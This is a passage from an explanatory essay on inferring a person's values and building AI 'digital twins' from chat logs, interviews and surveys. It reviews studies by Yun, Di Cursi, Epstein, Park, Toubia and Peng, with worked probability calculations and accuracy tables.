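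The remaining two explanations are harder to separate. Either Maria puts friends first, or she believes in one rule for everyone and loses her nerve. Research on inferring goals often assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning they usually pick the better option and slip at random. But Maria covers for friends every time, so an observer who assumed noisy rationality would conclude that she wants to. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that builds in particular biases, such as putting too much weight on the near future, while inferring a person's preferences. That helps when researchers know which bias to look for.

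An observer can also misread a person's values by not knowing their beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and stays in against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the better cards. These opposite aims lead to the same move because they come with opposite beliefs about who will win. Looking at how Alice reached her decision would reveal her aim, provided the observer knew what each part of the process meant.

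Text has an advantage over behaviour alone because people comment on what they do. If Maria covers for Daniel and then writes "I should have said something, I feel sick about it", she probably lost her nerve. The message is itself behaviour, so the proof still applies to it, and she might just be saying what sounds good. But an observer can make progress with the mild assumption that people usually mean what they say about their regrets. A developer can also ask her about the doubtful cases.

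All five explanations in the table make the same predictions, so the choice between them matters only when someone uses the twin to decide what to do for her. An assistant that thought she put friends first would help her keep Daniel's secret, while one that thought she had lost her nerve might help her write to the treasurer.

### How much one message can tell

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how far a message should move an observer from one explanation towards another. Suppose a developer is deciding between only two values for Maria: fairness to donors (F) and protecting herself (S). After a message m, the odds are:

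$$\frac{P(F \mid m)}{P(S \mid m)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(m \mid F)}{P(m \mid S)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the message is under each value.

In the log, friends sometimes ask Maria, who signs a charity's accounts, about padded invoices there, and she says she would report them. The developer starts with 50:50 odds on whether she cares about the donors or is protecting herself. She would say this with probability 0.8 in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and the odds are still 50:50 even after ten thousand such messages.

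Then someone asks her about a charity where she has signed nothing and would lose a friend by speaking up. The probability that she says she'd report it is 0.9 if her motive is fairness to the donors and 0.3 if it is self-protection. She says she would, so the likelihood ratio is 3 and the odds in favour of fairness move from even to 75:25. The same answer in a second, independent case like this one would move them to 90:10. If she had instead said in the first case that she'd keep quiet, the ratio would have been 0.1/0.7, and the probability that her motive was fairness would have fallen to 12.5 per cent.

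Real messages would rarely be exactly as likely under both values, and small differences add up. If each message has probability 0.51 under one value and 0.50 under the other, about 56 of them provide as much evidence as the single hard case. A long log of such messages might therefore reveal a good deal. But the developer would have to know the probabilities to within a percentage point. If the 0.51 and 0.50 were really the other way round, the same 56 messages would point to the wrong value. The messages would also have to be independent, which twenty texts from a single argument are not.

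The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 depend on a psychological assumption, that someone who cares about donors usually acts accordingly. An observer who believed that Maria always acts against her own aims would swap the two numbers and move to 25:75 on the same message. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, and the calculation only shows where the assumption enters. Selection also affects these probabilities, because each should include the chance that the message appears in the log at all. If Maria writes about her decisions only when she is proud of them, a developer who treats the log as a fair sample will get the likelihoods wrong.

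### What models assume when the evidence is tied

When a set of choices fits two explanations equally well, researchers can measure which one a language model tends to follow. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Value Benchmark* by pairing a value with a superficial feature and then separating the two.

They used 11 values, six from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and five from Schwartz. They also used 20 pairs of opposite superficial features that raters regarded as matters of taste, such as formal or informal language and frequent or minimal feedback. In each example, a user chose between two AI assistants. One user repeatedly chose a legal assistant that avoided causing harm and sent frequent updates over one that corrected past mistakes and sent few updates. Given up to 40 such choices, the model had to predict the user's next one, in which the assistant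 that avoided harm sent few updates and the one that corrected mistakes sent many.

Nine models picked the option that matched the value 30 per cent of the time on average (range 23 to 40 per cent). The other 70 per cent of the time, they followed the superficial feature. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones in three of five comparisons. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25 per cent, apparently because they kept returning to the superficial features in their reasoning. Explicitly telling them to follow the value raised the average only to 33 per cent.

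The 30 per cent figure measures the models' starting assumption that a surface habit explains a choice better than a principle does. It isn't a score on a test with a right answer, because the user's choices are exactly as likely if the user just likes frequent updates as if they hold the value. The likelihood ratio is 1, which would explain why 40 examples worked no better than a handful (0.30 against 0.31). For some users, the models' assumption would be correct. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction, and describe the perfect correlation between value and feature as a "worst-case" scenario.

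The result under explicit instructions is more worrying, because the models were told to follow the value and mostly didn't. When the researchers named the values behind the options, the models matched them accurately, so their difficulty seems to be inferring the value behind a set of choices.

The wording of the options may have made that harder than necessary. The instructions for writing them banned naming either value but allowed naming the superficial feature, so a model could often follow "frequent updates" from one example to the next by matching words. When the researchers tested the options with people, participants who had been told which value a user preferred predicted the matching choice 91 per cent of the time. This doesn't show how people would have done in the models' position, without being told the value.

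All the learning took place in the prompt, without fine-tuning, so the finding applies most directly to twins that work by prompting. If Maria discusses fairness mainly with fellow trustees, in full sentences, and chats with friends in fragments, a prompted twin might associate her concern for fairness with her formal register and drop that concern when answering a friend. The link between fairness and formality would be looser in a real log than in the experiment, because she must sometimes mention fairness in a fragment, and those messages would let a model separate the two.

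There is less evidence about fine-tuned twins. Training to predict the next utterance doesn't reward a model for choosing the value over the feature when the two always occur together, so the model's starting assumption would presumably determine which one it relies on here too. But training might change that assumption, and Ashkinaze and colleagues leave the question open. Their nine models, which include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, also date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. A developer could probably help by finding messages where Maria expresses the same value in different styles and including them in training.

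### Predicting a person without being like them

If a twin gets all this right and correctly predicts that Maria will speak up for the donors, it must contain some information about her values. But it may not share those values, just as a detective can know exactly what a thief wants without wanting it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a person is a different task from being one. He gives the example of someone making up a series of nonsense words that ends in "mongo". The speaker can say anything, but a predictor would need to know an extraordinary amount about the speaker to give "mongo" a 20 per cent chance in advance. Predicting a particular utterance is generally harder than producing a plausible one, so the training task does not limit a predictor to human ability.

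A person and a model can produce the same mistake for different reasons. If Maria always types "definately", she does so because she doesn't know the spelling. A model that predicts the error has to represent that she makes it, and can spell the word correctly when predicting someone else. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who studies a person, guesses which errors the person will make, and performs them, though she need not be prone to those errors herself. He concludes that it would be surprising if systems trained to predict people's words came to think as humans do.

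*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* gives a later version of the argument on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In this version, the actress learns to predict each drunk in a bar as an individual. Getting drunk would not help her, because she might start to confuse Alice with Carol, and any process that rewarded accurate predictions would steer her away from drinking. People often predict what an angry friend will do by imagining being angry themselves. That works because their brains are similar, but a language model doesn't start training with a brain like a human's.

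Yudkowsky's critics mostly accept that the task is hard but dispute what follows from it. Commenters on his post point out that a harder task need not lead to a different way of thinking, and that describing what a system is trained to do doesn't establish what the trained system is. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly argues that a human is a predictor of sensations at the same level that a language model is a predictor of tokens, and nobody thinks this fully explains human thought.

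For a model of one person, the argument shows that accurate prediction alone isn't evidence of shared values, but not that a predictor could never come to share them. The bar example depends on having many people to keep apart, and a model fine-tuned to produce only Maria's replies no longer has to switch between characters. There is also some evidence that training a model on one character can affect more than its performance of that character. Wu, Li and colleagues' "incapable" models, for instance, also chose "I don't know" more often on factual questions. We wouldn't expect an actress who had played that part to do worse in a quiz afterwards, though a language model might just be staying in role.

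Even in ordinary use, a twin can predict a person well without behaving like her. The developer's twin puts the odds at 75:25 that Maria is guided by fairness rather than self-protection. In a new case like the hard one, a Maria who cares about the donors would report 90 per cent of the time, and a Maria who protects herself would report 30 per cent of the time. The twin should therefore expect her to report with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, which is also 0.75. That is a sensible forecast, but it describes neither Maria. If the program picks its replies according to these probabilities, the twin will speak up for the donors in some conversations and protect itself in others, because it is uncertain about Maria, even though she is not inconsistent herself. Within a conversation, its earlier replies become part of the context and may keep it consistent, but each new conversation starts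 from the same 75 per cent.

### Whether imitation could become a copy

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, is more hopeful about imitation. Wyeth starts from a thought experiment where someone scans a person's brain and runs the scan as a program. This emulation would start with the person's own values and would probably care at least a little about the original person. Nobody can make such a scan today, so Wyeth proposes getting there gradually, with a program that learns to imitate a person from more and more information until it amounts to an emulation.

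Wyeth accepts Yudkowsky's actress argument as sound, and explains it in terms of how much computation prediction takes. If a developer already had a simulated Maria, a single run would produce one plausible reply. Finding the probability of a particular reply could take a great many runs, because the developer would have to count how often that reply came up, and a ten-word sentence might appear once in a million runs. Training on prediction requires those probabilities, so it may favour some cleverer method that doesn't simulate Maria at all.

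Wyeth suggests removing the simulation's disadvantage by making Maria's next action almost certain. If a simulated Maria always does the same thing in a given state, one run is enough both to produce the action and to predict it. Her messages reveal far too little about her state for this, so Wyeth would give the program recordings of her brain activity and other measurements from her body. A program with up-to-date recordings might merely detect a choice she had just made, so the recordings would get older as training went on, leaving the program more of the decision to work out. Wyeth also insists on training from scratch, because a large existing model might already be more capable than the person it imitates, which would make it dangerous if the imitation went wrong.

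Wyeth has several reservations. Imitation has to carry over to situations the person never faced during training, and Wyeth thinks this needs a better theory of how neural networks generalise than anyone has now. One commenter on the post doubts that such a theory is close, because machine learning has long struggled with unfamiliar conditions. In a note added to the top of the post, Wyeth says the biggest obstacle is instead that the recordings must contain everything that affects the person's actions. Otherwise the program has to learn to predict the outside world as well as imitate the person. Even a successful copy would drift from the original as the two had different experiences.

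The post reports no experiment, so it shows at most that a model that predicts a person might, under the right conditions, also become like them. A twin made from a message log meets almost none of those conditions. It has no brain recordings, it usually starts from a large existing model, and its training data is full of outside events. To predict Maria's half of the exchange about covering for Daniel on Friday, a model has to account for his hospital appointment, which has nothing to do with her mind.

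Wyeth also suspects that a person's values may be about as complicated as the person's whole mind, so that working them out exactly would require running that mind. If so, neither a profile of 19 numbers nor ten years of texts could contain all of Maria's values, although either might be enough to predict what she would do about Daniel.

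## Inferring values from a chat history

A developer can infer Maria's values by having a language model read her chat log and describe her, rather than by building a model that talks like her. The language model first lists the topics she brings up, with the messages that support each one. It then judges how much each value matters to her, for instance by filling in Schwartz's questionnaire on her behalf. Maria fills in the same questionnaire herself, and the developer compares the two sets of answers.

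Reproducing Maria's lower-case letters doesn't improve the performance of a model that produces only ratings, so learning her style no longer takes precedence over learning her values. But the model can still infer those values only from what she chose to write.

In the summer of 2025, Yun and colleagues tried to infer the values of 20 people from their chats with Day, a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and was told to act as a good friend. Each participant chatted with Day for about a month and had to complete at least eight sessions of five minutes or more. On average, they sent 159 messages over 24 days and talked for 3.3 hours, far more than the required 40 minutes. They talked about rodeos, video games, Thai food and guilt over a PhD.

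Yun and colleagues wanted values to come up naturally, so Day's basic instructions did not mention them. But at the start of each session another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the person's earlier messages and wrote Day a strategy. The researchers used two prompts for this, and in one they told Gemini to look for the person's "core motivations, fears, values". They also instructed Day to keep raising new topics. These logs therefore probably reveal more about a person's values than ordinary logs of the same length, such as Maria's texts with her friends.

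Each participant then had a two-hour interview built around three probes, which Yun and colleagues call extraction, embodiment and explanation.

Gemini processed the chats in short segments and extracted 2,207 topics, about 110 per person. The system merged near-duplicates and placed each topic under one or more of six headings, such as People, Work and Culture. Each topic had a score for how positively the person had spoken about it, a written explanation and links to the relevant messages. Participants explored the resulting map of their own chats, and 18 of the 20 agreed that it was accurate.

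For embodiment, a model answered questions in the participant's place. For explanation, Gemini filled in the 57-item questionnaire as the participant. For each item, it gave a score from 1 to 6, a confidence level, a reply in the participant's voice and evidence from the chats. Participants could read all of this after comparing the charts.

### How well the inferred values matched

The model's rating matched the participant's 30.1 per cent of the time and was within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. Yun and colleagues also report a rank correlation of about 0.58 between the two sets of value scores, which they call moderate.

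These figures are less impressive than they look. A die roll would land within one point of any rating from 2 to 5 half the time. Guessing the population average would presumably do better, but Yun and colleagues don't report how accurate that would be. The correlation may also be partly because most people rank the values in a similar order.

A more useful statistic in the paper is the quadratic weighted kappa, which Yun and colleagues calculated separately for each value. It compares the average squared gap between the model's rating and the person's with the average squared gap expected if the ratings were shuffled at random. Kappa is calculated by dividing the first average by the second and subtracting the result from 1. For example, averages of 1.2 and 2.0 give a kappa of 0.4. A kappa of 0 means the model's ratings match people's no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

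| Value | Same rating | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Universalism–concern | 27.0% | 57.1% | 0.35 |
| Benevolence–dependability | 38.1% | 79.4% | 0.24 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Conformity–rules | 14.3% | 57.1% | 0.12 |
| Self-direction–thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

The model's ratings of self-direction of thought were within one point of participants' own three-quarters of the time, yet they contained almost no information about who valued it more. This is partly because participants' answers to the three questionnaire items on this value barely correlated with each other, which left little for a model to predict. The model's humility ratings were within one point less often, but they had the highest kappa of all 19 values.

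The average kappa over the 19 values is 0.25. This is some evidence that a month of chat contains information about the individual, although part of the agreement could come from differences between the three items for each value. Each row is based on only about 60 pairs of ratings, so small differences between rows mean little. For the three values in Maria's problem with Daniel, the model would have had some success with fairness to strangers, less with loyalty to friends and hardly any with obedience to rules.

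The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Yun and colleagues suspect that its training data biased it towards openness to change. If the bias is the same for everyone, a developer could measure and subtract it. The researchers recommend regular calibration of this kind.

But the scores for tradition could also be low because the subject rarely came up in the chats. Only 6 per cent of the extracted topics came under Culture, and someone who keeps their family's customs may never mention them to a chatbot. In that case the error would vary with what each person brought up, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct it.

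In some cases, the model clearly treated silence as indifference. One participant rated the security and stability of his country 5, but the model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up. Another rated caring for nature 6, and the model also gave that a 2. The prompt required a score for every item, though the model could report low confidence.

In other cases the model had evidence and read too much into it. It scored one man 5 on having the power to make people do what he wants, partly because he enjoyed "psychoanalysing" the chatbot to get a reaction. He gave himself 2 and said he was just curious. Another participant rated being wealthy 5, but the model scored him 2, partly because he had eaten a cheap kebab for lunch.

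Indirect evidence worked better for a participant who rated national security 5. The model gave the same score based on his strategy games, his reading on AI risk and his plans for law school, although he had never discussed national security directly. So the method can find values that a keyword search would miss. But a developer who has only the log can't easily tell this inference from the one about the kebab.

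### What the stand-ins had to work with

In the embodiment probe, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered five questions as if it were the participant. Two questions were the same for everyone and concerned the duties of the wealthy and whether community matters more than individual freedom. The participant had written the other three earlier, as questions they would ask a possible friend. Each answer had four versions, and participants rated how much each version was like them, from 1 to 6, without knowing which was which.

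| What the model worked from | Wealth | Community | Own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's own 19 value scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random value scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the person's apparent views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

The notes in the top row were Gemini 2.5 Pro's strategy for Day, which contained insights about the person, shared memories and a profile of two or three paragraphs. One passage in the paper also lists the full chat history. The stand-in therefore inferred the person's values at least partly from another model's summary.

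The 19 value scores came from a questionnaire that takes about 20 minutes, and they did almost as well as a month of conversation. The chats seem to have helped most with facts and phrasing. One participant wrote a question about personality type. The stand-in with the notes guessed a type and was rated 6, while the one with only value scores answered that it had never looked into it and was rated 3. Other participants liked that the answers mentioned national parks or a fear of heights. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that a "like me" rating reflects both the position an answer takes and how it is expressed.

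Random values are also an easy comparison to beat, because they can describe a person who cares mainly about having fun and staying safe, and few participants would recognise themselves in that. A harder test would have used the average values of the other 19 participants, or the notes on a different participant. Without such a test, it isn't clear how much of the 4.8 reflects the individual and how much reflects views that most people in their early twenties would accept.

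### Feeling understood and being predicted

By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI systems can understand human values, but only 7 agreed that AI systems can have them. When participants compared a chart based on their own questionnaire answers with one the model had inferred, without knowing which was which, 15 preferred the questionnaire chart. So at least eight participants both preferred that chart and agreed that AI systems can understand human values.

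Those two results are compatible. The survey question was about AI in general, and a person can be impressed by the model's chart but still prefer the one built from their own answers. Some people who preferred the model's chart had sensible reasons. One had misread several questions, and another thought that Korean respondents like her tend to choose the middle of the scale. Self-reports have errors too, and the model may sometimes have corrected them.

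However, the 13 convinced participants are weak evidence that the inferred values were accurate. People usually feel understood after reading what the model has written, and a fluent explanation can change their minds. After reading the model's reasoning, the man whose country's security got a 2 said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The questionnaire comparison does test prediction, because the model scored the items from the chats alone, without seeing the participants' answers, and its scores could turn out to be wrong.

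If he had changed his answer from 5 to 2, the model would have looked right without having predicted anything, though he might also have learned something about himself. Another participant, who had rated caring for nature 5 and got a 2, thought the low score was fair because she did little for the cause. Participants' behaviour over the following months could help settle such cases, but the study did not track it. Yun and colleagues worry that people will defer to smooth explanations, and they suggest showing the case against each inference as well as the case for it.

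The sample was also small and unusual. Yun and colleagues recruited participants through their own networks, and their ages ranged from 20 to 29, with an average of 23. The participants came from 15 cultural backgrounds, but most were comfortable with technology, and many were moving country or starting degrees or careers. People at that stage may talk more about making their own choices and may be readier to accept a new account of who they are. Even in a random sample, 13 out of 20 would be consistent with a true share of about 41 to 85 per cent.

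### Whether a person's text improves on a guess

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparisons with typical answers that the chat study lacks, but it measures personality traits, not values. A trait is a tendency to feel or behave in a certain way, and a disorganised person can still think order is important. The results therefore bear only indirectly on values, but both studies use the same method, in which a model reads someone's text and fills in a questionnaire for them.

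The text came from 125 Facebook users who had each written at least 25 posts, about 870 words per person on average. Given a user's posts, four models answered a 60-item questionnaire as that user. The questionnaire covered the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Di Cursi and colleagues turned the answers into trait scores from 1 to 5 and measured how far these were from the user's real scores. They also ran the models without posts to get their default answers. Their main population baseline drew scores at random from the distribution in an earlier survey of more than 130,000 people.

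For openness, with the models answering one item at a time, the average errors were:

| Source of the score | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random draw from the population | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 without posts | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 with posts | 0.50 |
| Gemma 7B without posts | 0.47 |
| Gemma 7B with posts | 0.49 |

Both models easily beat the random draw, but Gemma did so without the person's posts, and adding them made its predictions slightly worse. GPT-4 improved with the posts, but only to about the level Gemma reached without them. The largest gains in the study came from models with poor default answers. For example, Llama 3.1's error on agreeableness fell from 1.33 to 0.68 with the posts, still higher than Gemma's 0.57 without them.

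A random draw is also a rather weak baseline, because its own scatter adds to the error. If scores follow a bell curve, always guessing the average gives about 0.71 times the error of a random draw from the same curve. For openness, that would be an error of around 0.48, about what the models achieved. This figure is rough because the Facebook users may differ from the larger population. Di Cursi and colleagues included the population average among their baselines but treated the random draw as the main one.

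They also split the users by their real scores. GPT-4's overall error on openness was 0.50, but it averaged about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter, which was worse than a random draw. Across models and traits, predictions for people at the extremes were often too moderate. GPT-4's scores for agreeableness were the clearest exception.

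To test whether the difficulty lay in inferring personality from Facebook posts, Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models each user's actual trait scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 then produced fitting answers across the whole range for extraversion and neuroticism, and had partial success with the other traits. The smaller models often stayed close to the usual answers at one end of the range or the other. A model that correctly inferred a user's values might therefore still fail to answer as someone with those values would.

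Longer texts did not reliably help either. When the researchers fed GPT-4 the six longest texts piece by piece, its error sometimes fell, sometimes stayed flat and sometimes rose. Gemma stopped giving valid answers beyond about 3,500 words. Similarly, adding more raw history did little to improve predictions in the smartwatch study by Samaradivakara and colleagues.

All four models are much older than the Gemini 2.5 Pro that Yun and colleagues used, and Di Cursi and colleagues accept that newer models may do better. Facebook posts also provide less information than conversations with a chatbot that keeps asking questions. The results still make the missing baseline in the chat study a serious gap, though they don't show that Gemini merely guessed typical values for the 20 participants.

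### Whose reading of a message is correct

Yun and colleagues compared the model's ratings with the participants' own. Researchers often don't have the writer's own ratings, so they ask readers to label the values in a text and treat the majority view as correct. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested how much readers agree.

After completing a short training exercise and passing a test, 1,079 Americans each read 30 posts from the social network X and scored how strongly each post expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values, from 0 to 6. The posts came from a set of 5,211 taken from US users' feeds, with preference given to those that GPT-4o had identified as expressing some value. One post was about how not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who read it saw concern for others in it and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

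For each post, the researchers correlated one reader's 19 scores with other sets of scores:

| Scores compared with an individual reader's | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no extra training | 0.165 |
| Another reader | 0.201 |
| The average of the other readers | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on readers' consensus | 0.294 |
| The fine-tuned model, adjusted to the individual reader | 0.334 |

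A correlation of 0.2 between two readers is very low, though Epstein and colleagues explain that their measure exaggerates the disagreement. If two readers each see a faint trace of one value in a post, but not the same one, they agree that the other 17 of the 19 values are absent, yet their correlation is slightly below zero. The correlation can't be calculated when a reader sees no values in a post, so the measure leaves out cases where both readers agree that there are none.

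Even so, a typical reader's score differed from the other readers' average by 1.1 points on the seven-point scale. Caring and humility had the largest gaps, at 1.6 points, followed by dependability at 1.5 and concern for people in general at 1.4. The last two are the values that conflict for Maria over Daniel. The gap for personal security was only 0.4, possibly because few posts expressed it and most readers scored it 0.

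Some of the disagreement came from the readers' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and both kinds of self-direction, how strongly readers held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post. Someone who prizes independence may find it in Maria's messages more readily than someone who doesn't.

To build the personalised model, Epstein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 600 posts that readers had largely agreed about. They also asked each reader 25 extra questions about posts that had divided people in an earlier trial. A random forest, a statistical method that averages many decision trees, then combined those answers with GPT-4o's scores to predict how the reader would score a new post. Its predictions were 66 per cent closer, in relative terms, to the reader's own scores than another reader's scores were. Most of the improvement over plain GPT-4o came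 from learning the consensus, which raised the correlation by 0.129, while adjusting to the individual added 0.040. The test used new posts but the same readers, so it doesn't show how well the method would work for a new person who had answered only the 25 questions.

The personalised model predicts what a reader will see in someone else's post. Epstein and colleagues did not ask the people who wrote the posts what they valued, so their results don't show how accurately anyone could read the writer's values. They conclude that there isn't always one true answer to the question of what a text expresses. It doesn't follow that there is no answer to what Maria values, and she may know perfectly well what she meant by a message that divides its readers. But if a developer paid people to label her log, their majority view would be a poor substitute for asking her. (Readers who had seen all ten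 years of it might agree more than people who see a single post by a stranger.)

An assistant that drafts Maria's messages would still benefit from considering how the recipient might read them. Daniel might take "I've got you" as a promise to keep quiet about the invoices, when Maria meant only that she would cover for him on Friday.

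## How closely simulated people match the real ones

Maria's log contains only what she happened to write. Researchers have built twins of people from interviews and surveys lasting two hours or more, then compared the twins' answers with the people's own. Few developers will have material this good about anyone's views, so the results roughly indicate how closely a twin made from a log could match a person at best.

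### Accuracy relative to a person's own consistency

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 2,058 US adults who answered 500 questions in early 2025. The questions took about two hours and covered personality, reasoning ability, spending habits and attitudes such as concern for the environment. Two weeks later, the participants answered 88 of the questions again. These came from 16 well-known experiments on judgement and a task in which people decided whether to buy 40 products at given prices. The researchers left them out of the prompts for the participants' simulated twins and used them to test how closely the twins matched the participants.

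Toubia and colleagues used the distance-based accuracy score that Peng and colleagues later adopted. On that score, the participants' second answers agreed with their first at 0.817. Peng and colleagues give the twins' accuracy as 0.72, and also report it as a normalised accuracy of 0.88, calculated like this:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{twin's accuracy}}{\text{person's self-consistency}} = \frac{0.72}{0.82} = 0.88$$

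A reader who has only the two figures for the twin can work backwards, since 0.72/0.88 gives a self-consistency of about 0.82.

The ratio allows for people's inconsistency but not for how easy the questions are. It can be high just because most people answer alike, as it was when typical answers scored 0.85 for Maria. It is more informative to start from the most common answer and ask how much of the remaining distance the twin covers:

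$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{twin's accuracy} - \text{accuracy of the most common answer}}{\text{self-consistency} - \text{accuracy of the most common answer}}$$

A model that gives everyone the most common answer scores zero.

### Twins made from two-hour interviews

The best-known simulated people come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). In the summer of 2024, an AI interviewer with a synthetic voice talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. Its script came from the American Voices Project, an earlier interview study of Americans' lives. The script starts with the person's life story and moves on to subjects such as race and contact with the police. A language model added about 82 follow-up questions per interview, and participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

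They then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey of people's attitudes and circumstances, and a personality questionnaire. They also played games for real money and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

Each twin is a language model with the person's transcript in its prompt. In the original set-up, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, a language model also generated assessments of the person from the transcript, as a social psychologist, economist or sociologist might.

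The original twins had a normalised accuracy of 85 per cent on the GSS. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on how to test personality clones, warns that this is not the share of answers the twins got right, and puts the figure for twins given only demographic facts at about 70 per cent. In a version of the study from late 2026, Park and colleagues replaced the original model, GPT-4o, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They also dropped 27 GSS questions that nearly repeated questions from the interview, which left 150. The last two columns below follow from the averages they report:

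| Basis for the answers | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.75 | 2% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
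| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

The twins based on interviews had a normalised accuracy of 0.87. A model that gave everyone the most common answer would score 0.75, so the interviews took the twins about halfway from that baseline to the participants' own consistency. That is a substantial gain, and it has to come from information about the individual. Twins based on a short self-description did no better than twins based on a list of demographic facts.

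A language model may not be necessary when survey answers are available. Park and colleagues trained decision trees, a conventional statistical method, on other participants' answers to the same questions. Given a person's demographics and survey responses, the trees matched 72.6 per cent of that person's answers. An open model, Qwen3.5-27B, matched 75.2 per cent after fine-tuning on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers. The prompted twin's main advantage is that it does not need a large group of people who have already answered the question, as both of these methods do.

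The interview twins get some answers right by retrieving them from the interview. The researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 to check the interviews of 200 participants, and it classified about one GSS question in ten as directly answered in the interview, for example when someone discussing their health said they were too ill to work. It classified about four in ten as having some basis for an inference, such as that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

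The participants' way of speaking contributed very little to the twins' accuracy. When the researchers turned the transcripts into bullet points, which removed the participants' phrasing, the twins still matched 68.7 per cent of answers, compared with 69.4 per cent for the full text. Deleting a random 80 per cent of each transcript lowered the figure only to 67.1 per cent.

Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. They say they designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company existed. The interviews are not public, for privacy reasons, so other researchers can't check the interview twins directly.

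### The same people, new questions

Peng and colleagues gave twins a harder test by inviting the *Twin-2K-500* participants back for 19 new studies. These measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular news article or apply for a particular job, and 1,784 people took part in at least one study. The twins ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
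|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model a person's five hundred answers improved accuracy by 0.014 over giving it no personal information, and by an amount indistinguishable from zero over giving it the demographic facts. The correlation improved more, but only to 0.197, which is still low. Participants' inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall. Even if people's answers correlated at just 0.5 with their own answers two weeks later, the standard correction for this inconsistency would raise 0.197 only to about 0.28.

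The correlation with an empty prompt is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and the version affected both their answers and the model's.

For one outcome, how much people felt a lack of control, the full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. With the full data, the twins' answers ranked people in closer to the right order but were about as far from the real answers as before.

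The researchers identify five distortions. The first is insufficient individuation, meaning that twins stay too close to the underlying model. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were 0.175 away from those the model gave with no personal data and 0.252 away from those of the people they represented. The second distortion is stereotyping. The full twins' answers were even closer to those of the demographic twins, at 0.132, so most of the 500 answers seem to have had little influence.

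Third, the twins were more accurate for some groups than others, particularly people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Fourth, the twins had an ideological bias. They trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, were more willing to pay taxes for everybody's healthcare, and were more comfortable with algorithms in hiring. The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins knew facts their counterparts didn't and chose the textbook answer more often.

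If Maria distrusts strangers because a dishonest accountant once ruined her parents, the first and fourth distortions suggest that her twin might answer like a more trusting person, even with that history in its prompt.

The result doesn't seem to depend much on the choice of model. The researchers also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the dataset. The highest correlation was 0.232, from the original GPT-4.1 with its random variation switched off. A summary a tenth as long as the full answers worked about as well as the answers themselves.

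### How 85 per cent and 0.20 can both be true

Suppose researchers ask 100 people whether they would report a friend for padding invoices, and 75 say yes. Their simulated twins answer no for ten people, correctly for five of them. The twins therefore match 75 people: 70 who said yes and 5 who said no. If 88 of the 100 people would repeat their answer two weeks later, the normalised accuracy is 75/88, or 0.85. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers is only 0.19. A model that answered yes for everyone would also match 75 people, and so have the same normalised accuracy.

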